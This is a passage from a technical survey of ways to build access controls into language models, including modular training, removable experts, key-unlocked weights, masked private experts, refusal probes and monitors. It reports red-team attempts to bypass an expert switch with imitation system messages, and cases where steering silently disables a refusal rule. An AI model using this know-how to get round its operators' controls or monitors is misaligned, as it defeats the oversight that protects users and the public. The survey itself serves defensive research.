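This design suits confidential documents very well. If all the documents about the unannounced product code-named "Maple" are in one domain, a user without access gets answers from a model that has never processed them, however the user words the question. This guarantee follows from the construction, so nobody has to estimate it from test prompts, but it depends on correct labels. If an engineer has copied the Maple plans into a repository that everyone can read, the model may repeat them to everyone.

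### Directing what training changes

Abilities are harder to separate than documents, because text about subjects like virology or computer security is scattered through the data for pretraining, the main training run, and a model learns these subjects while it learns language in general. A developer who wants a removable virology module has to control which weights the virology text changes.

Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses a rule to switch learning on or off in parts of a model. For each batch of training text, the training software calculates a gradient, which gives the direction to change each weight to reduce the error. Ordinary training then changes all the weights, but gradient routing first sets some of the gradients to zero based on the text's label, so the batch changes only the chosen weights.

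Suppose a model has two weights, a core weight a = 1 and a module weight b = 0, and its output is a + b. The target output for a virology text is 3. Both weights have the same gradient, so ordinary training raises them equally until a = 2 and b = 1. If the developer then removes the module, the output is 2, and half of what the model learned remains. With gradient routing, a stays at 1 and b rises to 2, so removing the module returns the output to 1, its value before training on the text.

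Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, apply gradient routing in a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). The MLP in each layer becomes one large core module, E₁, and several small ones, one for each restricted subject. The layer adds up the outputs of the modules that are on:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in).

Each m is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on. The model has no learned gate, so the operator's settings alone determine which modules run.

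The separation during training is looser than in the two-weight example. A batch of virology text always changes the virology module, but in the main experiment, half of the time it also changes the core. This makes the model better at virology but the separation less complete. The software also switches on a random module for a fifth of the general batches, so that the core learns to work with or without a module.

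Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, a rare programming language used as a stand-in for a company's private codebase. They compared it with five models trained on filtered data. One was trained on only the general text, and each of the other four was trained on the general text plus one subject. Filtering is the natural baseline because a model can't learn a subject from text it wasn't trained on.

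The researchers measure ability by the compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology text as well as an ordinary model does after 60% of its training. The table gives the ratios for a smaller experiment, in which a model with 26 million parameters was trained on children's stories and four of the 48 story topics stood in for restricted subjects. The last column shows the ratios after the researchers briefly trained the models on the missing topics to see how easily the ability came back.

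| Method | General stories | Permitted topics | Switched-off topics | Switched-off topics, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models, filtered data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Adapters on a core model | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning after training | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's ratio on a switched-off topic was 0.77, close to the 0.78 of the filtered models, which were trained on no stories about that topic. Both ratios are high because most of what helps a model predict one children's story also helps it predict others. GRAM was also close to filtering on the four realistic subjects, using one training run instead of five.

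For both filtering and GRAM, the ratio for switched-off subjects fell as models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mainly learn general language, which carries over to every subject, while larger ones gain more from text on the subject. If so, the method should work better on larger models. However, they trained only one model per method at 2 billion and at 5 billion parameters, and none near the size of a commercial system.

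Adapters on top of a core model also tracked filtering at every size, and they are simpler to build. GRAM did better in two other tests. In one, with all four modules switched on, GRAM predicted virology text as well as with the virology module alone, while the model with four adapters got worse. This matters for access lists because four modules that work in any combination give 16 models from one training run.

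The second test removed the labels from half of the training data. The ratio for switched-off subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with both filtering and adapters. Filtering treats an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the model learns from it. GRAM runs all its modules on unlabelled text, and most of the resulting change seems to occur in the virology module, which has already specialised. Roland and colleagues have not confirmed this explanation, but the result matters in practice because nobody can label every hacking tutorial on the web.

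These experiments measured only how well the models predict text. The models had not been further trained to act as assistants, and Roland and colleagues do not know whether that training would preserve the separation. They also expect any method of this kind to fail where a restricted ability overlaps heavily with a permitted one.

### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

A developer cannot use GRAM on a model that is already trained. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents REX, a method that takes a trained mixture-of-experts model and moves its hazardous knowledge into new experts, which the developer can then delete.

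The new experts begin as copies of old ones. In each layer, REX counts how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text, and it copies the eight experts with the largest difference. Suppose the router picks expert A for 30% of hazardous tokens and 28% of general ones, and expert B for 12% and 2%. REX would choose B over A, because the router picks A almost as often for general text. It also scales down the original B so that the copy does not compete with it.

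The developer then trains the model on both kinds of text under a rule that Jin and colleagues call selective gradient masking. Only the new experts are updated on hazardous text, and only the old ones on general text. The router is updated on both, and everything else stays frozen. The software also disables the new experts while the model processes general text. Because the old experts are trained only on general text, their hazardous knowledge fades.

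Two main penalties train the router to send hazardous tokens to the new experts. The first is λ·max(0, τ − z), where z is the average share of the routing weight that goes to the new experts on hazardous text and τ is the minimum share. With τ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.2λ for a share of 0.3 and zero for a share of 0.6. A matching penalty limits the share on general text. The second main penalty keeps the new experts out of the router's top choices for general tokens. After training, Jin and colleagues delete the new experts and apply a light round of RMU, the unlearning method from the previous section, to the remaining model.

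REX was tested on three open models with roughly 26 to 35 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge on which guessing gives 25%, and on MMLU, a general test. Both versions of each model include the unlearning step, so the new experts are the only difference between them.

| Model and subject | WMDP, original model | WMDP, new experts kept | WMDP, new experts deleted | MMLU, kept → deleted |
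|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biosecurity | 83.2 | 80.8 | 32.4 | 80.1 → 77.2 |
| Intern-S2, biosecurity | 83.4 | 61.9 | 29.6 | 82.4 → 81.0 |
| Gemma 4, biosecurity | 78.9 | 71.0 | 33.6 | 72.6 → 68.7 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 57.6 | 46.5 | 28.2 | 81.4 → 80.7 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 58.9 | 52.8 | 26.3 | 84.4 → 84.1 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 50.8 | 38.9 | 29.4 | 72.5 → 71.9 |

The new experts in Qwen3.5 hold biosecurity knowledge, since keeping them raises the biosecurity score from 32.4% to 80.8%. Other parts of the model hold it too, because the model still scored 62.9% when Jin and colleagues deleted the experts and skipped the unlearning. Unlearning alone, applied to the original model, lowered the score to 41.6%. So the low scores in the table come from both steps, and deletion alone lowers the score less than unlearning alone.

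The separation also removes some harmless knowledge, such as what a student might ask about viruses. On the biology and health subjects in MMLU, Intern-S2 scored 68.2% after REX and 85.8% after unlearning alone. On all other subjects, the two methods' scores were within about a point of each other.

Jin and colleagues' main argument for REX is that the removal survives further training. After instruction training on 250 million tokens that excluded life-science material, the public version of Qwen3.5 scored 42.8% on biosecurity, while a model treated only with unlearning was back at 78.8%. However, the 42.8% comes from training the complete model and deleting the experts afterwards, which only the developer can do. When the researchers deleted the experts first and then trained what was left, the score rose to 63.0%. This second result is the one that applies to anyone who downloads the public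 version and trains it further, because the experts are already gone.

A developer who serves both versions can bar the router from picking the new experts instead of deleting them. In every comparison Jin and colleagues made between the two methods, the scores agreed within the margin of error.

### A key that rearranges the weights

Both methods require the developer to keep the restricted module away from the public. El Feghali and colleagues propose instead to release everything in one set of weights and give authorised users a secret key. The key is a list of swaps, such as exchanging neuron 12 in layer 3 with neuron 40 in layer 9. The weights work as an ordinary public model without the key, but applying the swaps rearranges them into a different network with additional abilities.

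Swapping the parts of a finished model would ruin it, so the developer has to train both arrangements from the start. The swaps involve about 5% of the weights. During pretraining, these weights change only according to the errors of the keyed arrangement, while the other 95% change according to the errors of both. The public model therefore learns to rely on the other 95%. Afterwards the developer freezes those and trains the swappable weights on private data, minimising

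L = L_private + β · R,

where L_private measures the keyed model's errors on the private data, R measures how far the public model's predictions have drifted from their earlier values, and β sets how much the drift counts.

El Feghali and colleagues trained models with 180 and 650 million parameters. In one test, the keyed arrangement recalled all 400 facts it had memorised about invented people, while the public arrangement recalled none. In another, where the private ability was following instructions, the keyed arrangement's answers beat a reference model's more than 85% of the time, compared with about 15% for the public arrangement.

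Pretraining takes about 5% more computation if the keyed arrangement takes part in only every twentieth step. El Feghali and colleagues estimate that the key for a model with 100 billion parameters would take up less than 300 kilobytes, compared with about 2 gigabytes for an adapter that does a similar job.

El Feghali and colleagues then attacked their own model. Applying random parts of the key recovered almost nothing until the attacker had more than 90% of it. Training the public arrangement on half of the invented people revealed nothing about the other half, even after 100 passes through the data. Invented facts are a favourable test, though, because knowing one person's salary doesn't help an attacker work out another's. Break-in techniques resemble each other and the public literature, so an attacker who has some of them might recover much more. The researchers also found that the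 size of the weights partly reveals which ones the key moves, and they do not claim a cryptographic proof.

The design can have several levels of access, each of which includes the levels below it. In a test with three levels, the lowest key unlocked German, the next also unlocked Turkish and the highest also unlocked Spanish. This suits an organisation with ranked clearances. It suits a company less well if its security staff need one restricted subject and its virologists need another, because one group would also get access to the other's subject.

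### Three claims about private experts

"The restricted module did not run" and "the user could not get the restricted ability" are different claims, though people often treat them as the same. Huang and Singh (2026) separate the two in *Policy-Masked Private Experts*. They add private experts to a finished mixture-of-experts model and make three claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

1. An unauthorised request never runs a private expert.
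2. Training the private experts leaves every other weight unchanged.
3. The private experts make the model better at a given set of tasks.

The first claim depends on a mask. Let τ be 1 if the user has authorisation and 0 otherwise. Before the router picks its experts, the software adds 0 to the score of each expert this user may use and −∞ to the score of every other expert. Suppose a layer picks the two highest-scoring experts, and the scores are 2.0 and 1.0 for public experts A and B, and 3.0 and 2.5 for private experts C and D. Without a mask, the router would pick C and D. When τ = 0, the mask changes the scores of C and D to −∞, so the router has to pick A and B, however strongly the wording of the request favours C and D. When τ = 1, the mask removes A and B instead.

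Huang and Singh added 16 private experts in each of two layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, and trained them on examples of tool use. They then tried to bypass the switch in 64 scenarios, including prompts that imitated system messages, missing or malformed permissions, and batches that mixed users with different rights. No private expert ran in any of the 96 cases where the software should have denied access. Separate counters attached directly to the experts matched the routing log exactly.

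A conventional adapter behind a similar switch failed this test. With the switch off, the software still ran parts of the adapter 1,225 times, compared with about 2.9 million times with the switch on. This is probably a fault in that implementation and doesn't show that adapters can't work, but testing only the model's answers might not have revealed it.

The second claim also held. Huang and Singh compared a digital fingerprint of the public weights before and after each of three training runs, and the fingerprint had not changed.

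The evidence for the third claim is mixed. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed correctly. The last row is for DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a second open model that received private experts in the same way.

| Test of tool use | Original model | Private experts on |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks like those in training (ToolMind) | 56.0 | 61.0 |
| Tasks from another source (ToolFailBench) | 50.7 | 72.0 |
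| Tasks with complex constraints (CCTU) | 15.0 | 14.4 |
| Tasks like those in training, DeepSeek | 9.0 | 36.0 |

On the CCTU tasks, the switch worked perfectly but made no useful difference. The first row is also weak evidence, because a gain of five points on 100 tasks is a difference of only five answers.

The first claim can hold while a claim about capability fails, because the routing log records which weights ran but not what those weights can do. A stranger's request still passes through the attention parts, the public experts and every unmodified layer, all of which learned from a huge body of text. The original Qwen model completed more than half of the tasks in the first two rows without any private expert. Switching off the private experts therefore changes little for an ability that the public model already has.

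The first claim also depends on the company's identity service, routing code and handling of stored results all working correctly. If the serving software reused stored results from a staff member's request for a stranger, the stranger's answer would depend on the output of private experts, even though none of them ran for the stranger. Huang and Singh therefore label stored results with the permission under which the model produced them and reject any reuse across permissions.

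### The example rule with a trusted bit

To apply the example rule with private experts, a company would collect the documents it considers attack material and train the private experts on them. For each request, the server would look up the user in the staff record and set τ to 1 or 0.

The user's text cannot affect τ, because Huang and Singh's software accepts only a true-or-false value from the trusted source. It treats everything else as a denial, including a missing entry and the word "true" written as text. If the lookup fails, a staff member temporarily loses access, which is inconvenient but safe.

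The switch enforces the staff exception more reliably than any method in the previous sections. But it only restricts the attack experts to verified staff, so it doesn't enforce the main part of the rule. A stranger who asks for a break-in script still gets an answer from the public model, which may refuse if its developer trained it to, or may write the script from its general knowledge.

A developer could weaken the public part by training it with GRAM. In Roland and colleagues' experiment, the cybersecurity module learned from research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems. The core still learned from billions of tokens of ordinary code, which a programming assistant could hardly work without. Some of that code opens network connections and checks passwords.

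The company could also combine the switch with a probe. When τ = 0, the probe would trigger a refusal for requests that look like break-in instructions, and the private experts would serve the staff. The rule would then work as written, apart from the probe's errors. Without the probe, the locked-out administrator is in some ways better off, because she gets general help instead of a refusal.

### Switching between whole models

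An operator can also switch between complete models. Roland and colleagues regard this as the gold standard for access control, provided the developer trains each model without the data its users should not benefit from. But this is expensive, because the developer would have to train a model for every combination of restricted subjects and keep them all running, even those that few people use.

A cheaper option is to keep just two versions, a weakened one for the public and a full one for approved users. El Feghali and colleagues describe this kind of arrangement as current practice. They cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's trusted access for cyber defence, both from 2026, as examples of developers restricting abilities to authorised users.

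The switch can depend on the topic as well as the user. A classifier might send conversations about self-harm to a more carefully trained model, or send a suspicious request about computer security to a weaker fallback model. The fallback is gentler than a refusal because harmless users misjudged by the classifier still get an answer.

In both cases the switch lies outside the network. If A and B are the two models and x is the request, the software computes

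A(x) if the condition holds, and B(x) otherwise.

It makes this choice before either model runs, using the text or the user's record, and does not change the calculation inside either one. By contrast, the private-expert mask takes effect partway through a calculation, after dozens of shared layers have processed the request.

A rule can have its condition inside the network and its action outside it, as when a probe inside model A flags a conversation and the software then hands it to model B. The handover takes extra time because B can't use A's activations and has to read the whole conversation from the beginning.

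An operator that rents its models and has no access to their weights can also install the switch, because the switch only has to pass text to one model or another.

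## How closely can an internal rule match the written policy?

An internal rule can match a policy exactly if the policy is a statement about numbers. For a policy about meaning, such as the ban on break-in instructions, the match is only approximate, because someone has to turn the words into labelled examples, the examples into a direction or feature, and the resulting score into a decision. Each step can change what the internal rule covers.

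### An exact guarantee

Engineers sometimes know that a network's output should follow a straight line for some of its inputs, for example because of a physical law. Ordinary training gets the output close to the line but doesn't guarantee an exact match. *POLICE* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) presents a method that guarantees the network is affine on a chosen region of inputs, so inside that region the output is f(x) = Ax + c for some fixed A and c.

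The method applies to networks whose neurons use ReLU or a similar function. A ReLU neuron computes the pre-activation z = w·x + b and outputs z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is linear in z on either side of z = 0, the only point where its slope changes. The whole network is therefore affine on any region where no neuron's z changes sign.

It is enough to check the corners of a region, provided the region is convex, because every point in it is then a weighted average of the corners. In the first layer, z at any point is the same weighted average of the values of z at the corners. If none of those values is negative, z isn't negative anywhere in the region, and likewise if none is positive. Each neuron therefore passes on z throughout the region or outputs zero throughout it. This makes the layer's output affine there, so the same argument works for each later layer in turn.

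POLICE makes the signs match by changing the bias b. For each neuron, it computes z at every corner, finds the sign that most corners share, and shifts b just far enough to give z that sign at the other corners.

For example, suppose a single neuron has z = x₁ + x₂ − 1 and the region is a triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). At the corners, z is −1, 1 and 1. Most are positive, so POLICE raises the bias by 1, which changes the values to 0, 2 and 2. Before the shift, the neuron's outputs at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) were 0, 0 and 1, which do not lie on a straight line. After the shift they are 0, 1 and 2, which do. The neuron still bends outside the triangle, since its output at (−1, 0) is 0 instead of the −1 that a straight line would give.

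A limit on the output is then easy to verify. The neuron's highest output at a corner is 2, so no input in the triangle can produce more than 2.

The software recalculates the shifts at each training step, which lets the other weights adapt to them. In Balestriero and LeCun's measurements, training took 1.4 to 6.6 times as long. After training, the engineer stores the final shifts in the biases, and the network runs as fast as an ordinary one.

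POLICE handles only one region. If an engineer gives two separate regions the same signs, the network becomes affine on everything between them as well. *mPOLICE* (Ataei, Cheong and Butscher, 2025) solves this by giving each region its own pattern of signs, which requires changing the weights as well as the biases. Suppose a neuron computes z = wx + b with a positive w, and z should be at least 0 on the interval from 0 to 1 and at most 0 on the interval from 2 to 3. The first condition requires b ≥ 0 and the second requires b ≤ −3w, so no bias can meet both. With w = −1 and b = 1.5, both conditions are met, because z falls from 1.5 to 0.5 over the first interval and from −0.5 to −1.5 over the second. mPOLICE searches for the smallest change to the weights and biases that produces the required signs.

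In one test, a network learned a sine curve under two rules: its output had to stay at about 0.87 on one interval and at or below −0.5 on another. The method makes the output exactly straight on each interval, but training only brings the values at the ends of the interval within a set tolerance of the required ones. The measured violation of the rules fell from 0.026 to 0.0008, while the mean squared error on the rest of the curve rose from 0.0044 to 0.0072.

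In *Enforcing Hard Linear Constraints in Deep Learning Models with Decision Rules*, Flores et al. (2025) extend the guarantee to every possible input. They take a weighted average of the outputs of two networks, one trained for accuracy and one built to satisfy the constraints, and choose the averaging weights so that the result also satisfies the constraints. An engineer still has to write the constraints as linear formulas.

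### Nobody can draw the region

To use POLICE for the example rule, a developer would need the corners of the region of inputs that are requests for break-in instructions. A box in 4,096-dimensional space has 2^4096 corners, but the simplest solid shape in that space, the equivalent of a triangle, has only 4,097, so the number of corners isn't the main problem.

The main problem is that requests with the same meaning don't form a convex shape. The average of two break-in requests, taken as lists of token vectors, probably doesn't correspond to any sentence. The same request in Tamil, or written as a short story, lies elsewhere. "How do I keep people out of a server?" is close to "How do I get people into a server?" despite the difference in meaning. A locked-out administrator and a burglar may also send the same text, so no boundary between inputs can separate the two people.

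If someone could draw the region, they would have a perfect test for break-in requests. They could put that test in an ordinary input filter instead of changing the network.

It is hard to find all the inputs for which a network has a given property, even when the property is stated in numbers. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* classes this problem as #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a logic puzzle. The paper therefore offers an approximation that is correct with a stated probability.

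There are also technical obstacles. Most current language models replace ReLU with smooth functions, which Balestriero and LeCun left for later work. A refusal is also a text that the model produces over many passes, so "refuse" is not a linear condition on one output.

A region in the activations is much easier to define. Every probe with a threshold defines one, consisting of all activations h for which w·h + b > t, and the serving software can apply this boundary exactly. But the region contains whatever the probe has learned to score highly, which may not be what the policy describes.

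### From the policy to a threshold

The policy forbids "working instructions for breaking into computer systems". To build a detector, someone collects examples and labels each one as forbidden or allowed. In doing so, they decide questions the policy left open, such as whether a student's exercise on a deliberately vulnerable machine counts. If two labellers disagree, the detector learns some mixture of their views, and the policy's author may never find out.

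The choice of allowed examples matters just as much. Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is high for texts about computer security, and the second for texts with step-by-step instructions. (The numbers in real activations don't have such clear meanings.) The forbidden examples are two break-in scripts, at (4, 3) and (4, 5). For the allowed examples, an engineer could use everyday questions at (0, 1) and (0, 3), harmless security questions at (4, 0) and (4, 2), or all four.

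The direction is the mean of the forbidden examples minus the mean of the allowed ones, as with a steering vector. The score is the dot product of this direction and the activation. The threshold lies halfway between the lowest forbidden score and the highest allowed one. The table shows what happens to three requests.

| Request | Activation | Everyday questions only: direction (4, 2), threshold 14 | Security questions only: direction (0, 3), threshold 7.5 | Both: direction (2, 2.5), threshold 14.25 |
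|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in script | (4, 5) | 26, refuse | 15, refuse | 20.5, refuse |
| General account of password attacks | (4, 0) | 16, refuse | 0, answer | 8, answer |
| Cake recipe | (0, 5) | 10, answer | 15, refuse | 12.5, answer |

With everyday questions alone, the detector mostly learns to recognise computer security, and it blocks a general account that the policy allows. With security questions alone, it learns to recognise instructions of any kind and blocks the cake recipe. All three detectors separate their own examples perfectly, so the engineer would notice these mistakes only by testing other kinds of request. CAST's collapse on school mathematics, described earlier, had a similar cause.

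A rule based on features has the same difficulty because someone has to choose the features. Zhang and colleagues chose theirs by category of harm, and the category closest to the example rule is cybercrime, which is broader than break-ins. The cybercrime rule for Gemma-3-4B fired on 90% of cybercrime prompts, but also on 47% of prompts about other illegal activity, 25% of those about chemical and biological weapons, and 9% of the harmless XSTest prompts. The Qwen3-4B version was more precise, firing on 27% of the prompts about illegal activity. Some overlap is natural, since cybercrime is illegal, but an operator who wanted to forbid only break-ins would refuse many requests for reasons that aren't in its policy.

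An internal rule probably can't capture the word "working" at all. A script works if it succeeds against a real system, and neither the labels nor the activations record whether anyone has tried it. A detector can learn to recognise text that looks like working instructions, but it would then give a script that fails because of one wrong line about the same score as one that works, even though the policy doesn't forbid the failing script.

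The last step is to choose a threshold. The policy doesn't specify one, so the engineer has to weigh false alarms against missed attacks, as Kramár and colleagues did. This is a policy decision, and the people who wrote the policy are better placed to make it than the engineer.

An operator can find some of these errors once the rule is running. For every intervention, Zhang and colleagues' software records the rule that caused it, the score, the threshold, the token where it occurred and the policy version. The people who wrote the policy could read a sample of the refused requests and mark the ones they had meant to allow, and the engineer could add those to the examples. Harmful requests that the rule missed are harder to find, because the software doesn't record an intervention for them.

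### Is refusal one direction?

The method above assumes that the policy's concept corresponds to a single direction in the model. Two studies from autumn 2026 test this assumption for refusal, the behaviour that most steering rules are meant to produce.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) measure how many directions it takes to control refusal reliably. They call the smallest sufficient number the steering dimensionality. Each added direction improves control up to that number, but adding more helps little. They compare refusals of harmful requests, which come from a model's safety training, with refusals of harmless questions by a model told to refuse everything. The study uses two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B.

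Adding one direction for safety refusals made the models refuse harmless questions almost as reliably as adding several did. Even five directions did not reliably control refusals that follow from an instruction, and directions that could suppress safety refusals had little effect on them.

More than one direction can control refusals, however. Wang and colleagues extracted directions with three statistical methods. All three gave good control of safety refusals on Qwen, and two did on Llama. If several different directions work, success with one doesn't show that it is the model's own representation of refusal.

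The difference between the two kinds of refusal matters to an operator with its own restrictions. If a system prompt tells the model not to discuss the product "Maple", the resulting refusals come from that instruction, not safety training, so a detector built on the safety direction may miss them. This is an inference from steering experiments that used only 50 prompts per test. Wang and colleagues also derived the safety directions from prompts and the other directions from complete answers, which could account for part of the difference.

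*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares refusals for safety with refusals for lack of knowledge. For example, a model may decline to give someone's phone number because the person is private or because the person doesn't exist. Son and colleagues built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts: one that a model should refuse for safety, one that it should refuse for lack of knowledge, and a harmless, answerable version of each. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, both as released and after further training on the two kinds of refusal.

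For each kind of refusal, Son and colleagues subtracted the mean activation of the answerable prompts from that of the refused ones. At the layer where the two resulting directions were most alike, the angle between them was 37 to 46 degrees (a cosine of 0.70 to 0.79), so the two kinds of refusal share much of their direction but not all. The parts specific to each kind appeared mainly in the later layers, and they conclude that the models first commit to refusing and then specify the reason.

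A probe trained on one kind did not always work on the other.

| Probe trained on | Accuracy on safety refusals | Accuracy on knowledge refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety refusals | 82–86% | 81–86% |
| Knowledge refusals | 58–63% | 95–96% |

The probe trained on safety refusals was about as good at detecting questions about nonexistent people and documents as at detecting the unsafe requests it was trained on. A safety rule that used this probe could therefore fire on a question the model merely cannot answer, and the log would record the wrong reason. Including unanswerable questions among the allowed examples should reduce this problem. The prompts were unusually clear cases, because Son and colleagues kept only the sets on which all six models refused and answered as intended.

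These results are compatible with those of Wang and colleagues, because refusing on instruction differs from refusing for lack of knowledge. Together, the two sets of results suggest that "refusal" is too broad a label for a rule's condition. One direction may be enough to make a model refuse, but we can't tell from that direction why the model is refusing.

### Where a model judges the condition

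An operator can also write the rule as text in the prompt and read from the activations whether the model judges the rule's condition to be true. This would avoid some of the translation, because the model would interpret the policy's own wording. *Test, then Route* (Thavarasa and Sukumar, 2026) located this judgement inside three open models for very simple rules.

The rule in Thavarasa and Sukumar's main experiment is "if the number is greater than 5, output dog, otherwise output cat". After eight examples, the model receives a number, say 8, and answers "dog". They then run the model again on a different prompt, copy one layer's activation at the last token, and insert it into the first run. This is called activation patching.

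The most informative second prompt reverses the rule (cat for numbers above 5, otherwise dog) and gives the number 3. The condition is now false, but the correct answer is again "dog", and each run produces it when left alone. When the researchers copied the activation at layer 22 of Gemma-3-4B from this run into the first, the first run nearly always answered "cat". The copied activation must have carried the information that the condition was false, and the first run then applied its own version of the rule. When they copied the activation one layer later, the answer stayed "dog", because by then the activation carried the answer word.

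The researchers repeated the test in six languages on each of the three models. In 17 of the 18 combinations, the middle layers met a strict criterion set in advance, and the remaining combination narrowly missed it. On Gemma-3-4B, the same pattern appeared with the answers "block" and "allow" and with other conditions, such as whether a letter is a vowel.

They did not find a comparable part of the model that carries out the action. They trained a direction that swapped "dog" and "cat" almost perfectly, but it swapped "fox" and "owl" at most 1.3% of the time. A general way to control the condition therefore seems more feasible than a general way to control the action.

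Thavarasa and Sukumar suggest using the condition for monitoring. If a system prompt forbids instructions for break-ins, a monitor might detect in the middle layers that the model has classified a request as forbidden, and raise an alarm if the model answers anyway. But nobody has shown this for a vague condition. The researchers used artificial rules with clear answers, short outputs, and models of at most 12 billion parameters, and they ran each combination only once. They don't know whether the result holds for the largest models or for free text. The monitor would also show only how the model classified the request, which may differ from what the policy's author meant.

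### Several rules at once

A policy contains many rules, and matching each one closely doesn't guarantee that the combined rules match the whole policy. Rules that can only refuse can be combined safely, but a rule that steers the model changes the activations that the other rules read.

Suppose a refusal rule uses the score s = w·h + b, and a steering rule adds αv to the same activation before the software computes the score. The new score is

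s′ = w·(h + αv) + b = s + α(w·v).

The score stays the same only if w·v = 0, that is, if the two directions are at right angles. With h = (4, 3), w = (1, 0), b = 0 and a threshold of 3.8, the score is 4 and the software refuses the request. If the steering rule first adds half of v = (−1, 4), the score falls to 3.5 and the software releases the answer. This is harmless if the steering has made the answer safe, but if it has only lowered the score, the steering rule has disabled the refusal rule.

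Zhang and colleagues propose that each rule in such a policy should declare which activations it reads, such as those captured before the steering takes effect, but they haven't built this. In the example, the server would copy (4, 3) before changing it, so the refusal rule would fire as intended.

The declaration solves the problem only when both rules act at the same layer on the same token. If the software steers at layer 15 and the refusal rule reads layer 22, the unsteered activation at layer 22 never exists, because layer 22 has received steered input. Later tokens have a similar problem, since the model computes them from text and stored results that the steering has already affected. The server could run a second, unsteered copy of the model, but this would roughly double the computation. It would take less computation to check the prompt with all the refusal rules first and steer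 only if none of them fires.

The operator also has to decide whether a rule reads the activations before or after steering. Before is right for a rule about what the user asked for, but a rule about what the user receives should read them afterwards, because otherwise it may refuse an answer that the steering has already made safe.

Access control has standard ways to settle conflicts between rules. In XACML, a common language for access policies, an administrator chooses one in advance. Under "deny-overrides", a single refusal overrides any number of permissions. Under "permit-overrides", a single permission overrides any number of refusals. Under "first-applicable", the first rule in the list whose condition holds determines the result.

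The choice determines what happens to the staff exception. Suppose one rule refuses break-in instructions, a second refuses help with biological weapons, and a third permits requests from security staff. Deny-overrides makes the exception useless, because the first rule still refuses the staff. Permit-overrides allows the staff to get break-in instructions, but also help with biological weapons. First-applicable works if the administrator puts the biological rule first, the staff permission second and the break-in rule last. But if a colleague later adds a refusal rule at the end of the list, it won't apply to security staff, because the permission comes before it. Zhang and colleagues' design amounts to deny-overrides without any permissions.

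These methods were designed for rules that return a verdict, and checking one rule in an access-control system doesn't normally change the evidence for the next. Steering rules instead apply vectors, which add up when several rules are triggered. An operator could still use a fixed order by letting any refusal prevail and otherwise applying only the highest-priority steering rule. This avoids untested combinations, but the lower-priority rules then have no effect. If a request triggered both a rule to suggest a safe alternative and a rule to use simple language, the user might get a safe alternative in language that is hard to understand.

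## Who can install such a rule, and does it last?

Only someone who controls the computer that runs a model can put a rule inside the model, which in practice means the developer or an operator with its own copy of the weights. The rule may not last, because further training can disturb it and anyone who downloads the weights can leave out any part of the rule that is separate software.

### Who has the access

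| Party | What it controls | Internal rules it can install |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, weights and often the servers | All four kinds |
| Operator with downloaded weights | Its copy of the weights and its own servers | All four kinds, though switching components requires a model with separable parts |
| Business using a model through an interface | The text it sends and what it does with the answer | None directly, though some providers let customers fine-tune a model |
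| Platform that hosts weights for download | Who can download them | None |
| Regulator | Legal orders and penalties | None directly, though it can order others to act |

A business that rents a closed model exchanges only text with the provider, so it depends on the controls the provider offers. Ansari examined the May 2026 documentation of Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google Vertex AI and found no way for customers to monitor activations. None of the four tells customers which experts a request used, although every mixture-of-experts model generates this information as it runs.

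Customers do get filters. Amazon sells a configurable filter, OpenAI offers a free classifier, and Google lets customers choose among five thresholds for each of four categories of harm. Google's thresholds resemble those of an internal rule, but customers can't replace the detector behind them with their own probe.

Providers probably have practical reasons for this. Many customers share the same servers, so one customer's steering code would run in the middle of a calculation that also serves others. Activations also take up a lot of space. If a layer produces 4,096 two-byte numbers for each token, a 300-token answer generates about 2.5 megabytes at that layer alone, compared with one or two kilobytes of text. A provider could avoid both problems by training a probe on the customer's labelled examples and running it on its own servers, but the customer would then have to trust that the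 probe was running.

The business could instead run an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, on its own servers, but that model would probably be less capable. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open models only several months behind the best closed ones, while *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the gap at about a year.

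Platforms that host models have a different kind of control, because they can restrict access to a model without knowing anything about its activations. In 2022, a YouTuber uploaded GPT-4chan, a model he had trained on posts from a notoriously abusive message board, to the hosting platform Hugging Face. Gorwa and Veale recount that the company first considered keeping the model online with more disclaimers and without the features for running it with a click, but eventually blocked access altogether. A host cannot, however, recall copies that people have already downloaded.

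### Which controls are ready, and against whom

A regulator that wants to control how people use models needs to know which controls exist and whom they would stop. Ansari's taxonomy of September 2026 covers twenty mechanisms that apply while a model is running: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Each has one of four readiness ratings:

- currently deployable: a major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use
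- near-term: the technology exists but needs two to three years of integration or scaling
- requires research and development: key components are missing, and the work would take five to ten years
- speculative: only the idea exists

Fifteen mechanisms are currently deployable, two are near-term, two require research and one is speculative. The top rating applies only to the underlying technology. It doesn't mean that a regulator could rely on the mechanism or that an outsider could check it.

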